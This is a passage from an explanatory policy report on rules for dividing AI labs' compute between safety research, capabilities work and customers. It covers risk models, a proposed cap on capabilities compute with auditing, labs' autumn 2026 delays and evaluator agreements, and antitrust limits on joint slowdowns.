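| The best plan found in which capabilities research may also give up compute | 50–51% |

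The early start accounts for the difference between 58% and 51%. The same plan reaches 14% if it starts from 25% instead of 75%. Early safety research protects everything that comes later, and it takes less away from customers because the models are weaker and the lab has fewer chips. A legal minimum that stays the same every year would miss much of this benefit.

Whether capabilities research should also give up compute depends on customers' share of compute after the period ends, when the lab no longer needs that research. A percentage point taken from research lowers the hazard by 25% more than a point taken from customers, because slower progress gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each new capability. Taking the point from research also delays the end of the period by about three days. If customers can use all the compute freed when the period ends, their share rises to 95%,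 so they lose a lot from each day of delay and would lose less by giving up the safety compute themselves during the period. If their share stays at 45%, they lose little from delay, and research should give up compute too. The two options break even when customers' share after the period is 63.5%.

That threshold is much less certain than the decimal suggests, because it assumes that the value of customer services rises with the square root of their quantity. If the value levels off faster (a power of 0.25), the threshold is 240%, so research should always contribute compute. If it levels off more slowly (a power of 0.75), the threshold is 43%, and compute should come from customer services even if customers could never use more than 45% of the total. The lab's current split of compute also matters. In Gan's baseline, research should contribute in every case once it takes more than 64% of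 a lab's compute, and Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that such a lab should free compute for extra safety by slowing its capabilities work. But not all of the 73% is research, so research's share could be below 64%.

The main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments. The project gave the 18 months and the 75% "for the sake of example", along with a guess that strict regulation of risk could reduce the 75% to around 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the period and works out from it how productive safety research must be, which gives the 0.086. So the most important number for the share view, how much risk a given share of safety work removes, is based on a guess about the effect of regulation. Gan says his results "are not estimates".

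Some of the conclusions hold when these inputs change. The threshold is still 63.5% if the chance at full speed is 25%. But if safety research is only a tenth as productive, the threshold falls to 38%, and customers should bear the loss whether or not they can use the freed compute later. The fall from 75% to 51% also depends on the danger ending with the period. In a variant where it continues, one of Gan's fixed rules with the same loss to customers leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99%.

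Gan also tests rules that a regulator has to choose before knowing how safety research works. Not knowing how productive the research is raises risk by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with an informed choice among similar rules, but not knowing whether it also advances capabilities can raise risk by 5.9 points. It is therefore worth a good deal of effort to find out how much capabilities progress results from safety spending.

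### Larsen and Dean's limit on capabilities compute

Larsen and Dean propose limiting capabilities compute directly. They count any work with a capabilities benefit toward the limit, even if it also benefits safety. In their example, a lab cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities from 66% to 20%.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
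| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research without a significant capabilities benefit | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Of the 46 points taken from capabilities, 32 go to customers and only 7 to other research, so the proposal would make labs safer mostly by slowing them down. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, the lab drops to 55% of its former pace. But if its total compute quadruples every year, its capabilities compute returns to its former level after about ten months, or about 13 months with a limit of 15%. The 13 months are close to Larsen and Dean's own rough estimate, on the AI Futures Project's blog, that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of AI improving AI by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to set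 up something more durable.

To show that it complies, a lab would record all its compute use in chip-hours, with details such as who ran each job and which code and data it used. AI systems and people would sort the jobs into capabilities and everything else. The lab would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as non-capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the report. Larsen and Dean want labs to make these disclosures where a false statement has legal consequences, for example in their financial reports.

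They concede that a lab determined to cheat could defeat this basic method. It could do its capabilities work on another company's chips or describe it as something else. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, a lab that reports 20% for capabilities might really be using 26%, which would make its research about 14% faster than the limit allows. That seems tolerable when the alternative is 66%. The same error would make a rule on safety's share unworkable, since research outside capabilities takes up only 4% of compute in the example before the cut, and Anthropic's own figure for safety is about 6% of research compute. Even an audit accurate enough to enforce a large cut in capabilities might not show whether a lab had doubled its safety research.

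Counting all shared work as capabilities makes it harder for labs to hide capabilities work, but it may discourage some of the safety work they are most willing to do. Suppose 10% of a lab's compute goes to training that serves safety and capabilities equally. Under a 20% limit on capabilities compute, that training uses up half of the lab's allowance, and a lab worried about its rivals may cut it first.

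Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on what goes into AI research depends on verified accounts, including rules that don't mention compute. For instance, a lab that has promised to wait before using a new model internally could break that promise by running the model on chips that nobody monitors.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress would apply any such limit only after a company's automated AI research had become severely risky. Governments would first define that threshold, then push any company that passed it to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would spare the small lab as long as its research stayed below the threshold, but someone would have to notice in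 time that a company had crossed it. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, and one of their tests for any policy is that it shouldn't put the more cautious labs at a disadvantage.

### What the labs did in the autumn of 2026

No law yet required any of this when Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train its models and run them efficiently. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports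 that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay was meant to meet "a higher standard of safety".

One hundred people are about 2% of the roughly 5,300 that Anthropic employed in September, though probably a much larger share of its best researchers. The transfer raises the amount and share of staff time spent on safety, and takes people away from capabilities. The amount of compute that moved with them is unclear. The effect of the delay depends on what the company does in the meantime. If the remaining researchers spend the six weeks improving their training methods, the January model could be better than the November model would have been. Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. One use of the time was building restricted computing clusters that make it harder to steal a model.

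OpenAI has concentrated on conditions for training, using and releasing models. In November, it wrote that it was pausing internal training or holding back models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. These conditions are closer to the AI Futures Project's limit on risk than to any spending rule, except that OpenAI sets the standard and decides whether it has met it.

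On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed from the published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The first assessments are about alignment and safeguards. They could show whether OpenAI's monitoring works, but they won't audit how it divides its compute.

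### Joint limits and antitrust law

A lab that slows down alone risks losing ground to rivals, as the race models predict. Labs could avoid this by agreeing on a limit, but such an agreement may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as competitors agreeing to restrict output. If restricting output is the agreement's only purpose, it is illegal per se, meaning the court doesn't weigh its benefits, so a safety justification is unlikely to save it. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits against the harm to competition.

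According to Holland & Knight, a court would view a promise to slow capabilities together very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. By that reasoning, labs could probably agree on a minimum amount for safety more easily than on a limit for capabilities, though the limit would slow them down more. A minimum share falls somewhere in between, depending on its size and what counts toward it. A promise to spend 5% on safety restrains almost nothing, but if labs promised to keep 95% of compute for safety and customers, they would be limiting capabilities to the remaining 5%.

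An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection from antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some kinds of coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". His proposal for embedded evaluators avoids the antitrust problem because each lab can let them in without making an agreement with its competitors. Legislation that set the same limit for every lab would avoid it too.

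An American law wouldn't bind Chinese labs, though. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy. The article also argues that giving up a large share of compute would set American labs back less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. It concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The same argument suggests that such limits wouldn't delay AI progress by much.
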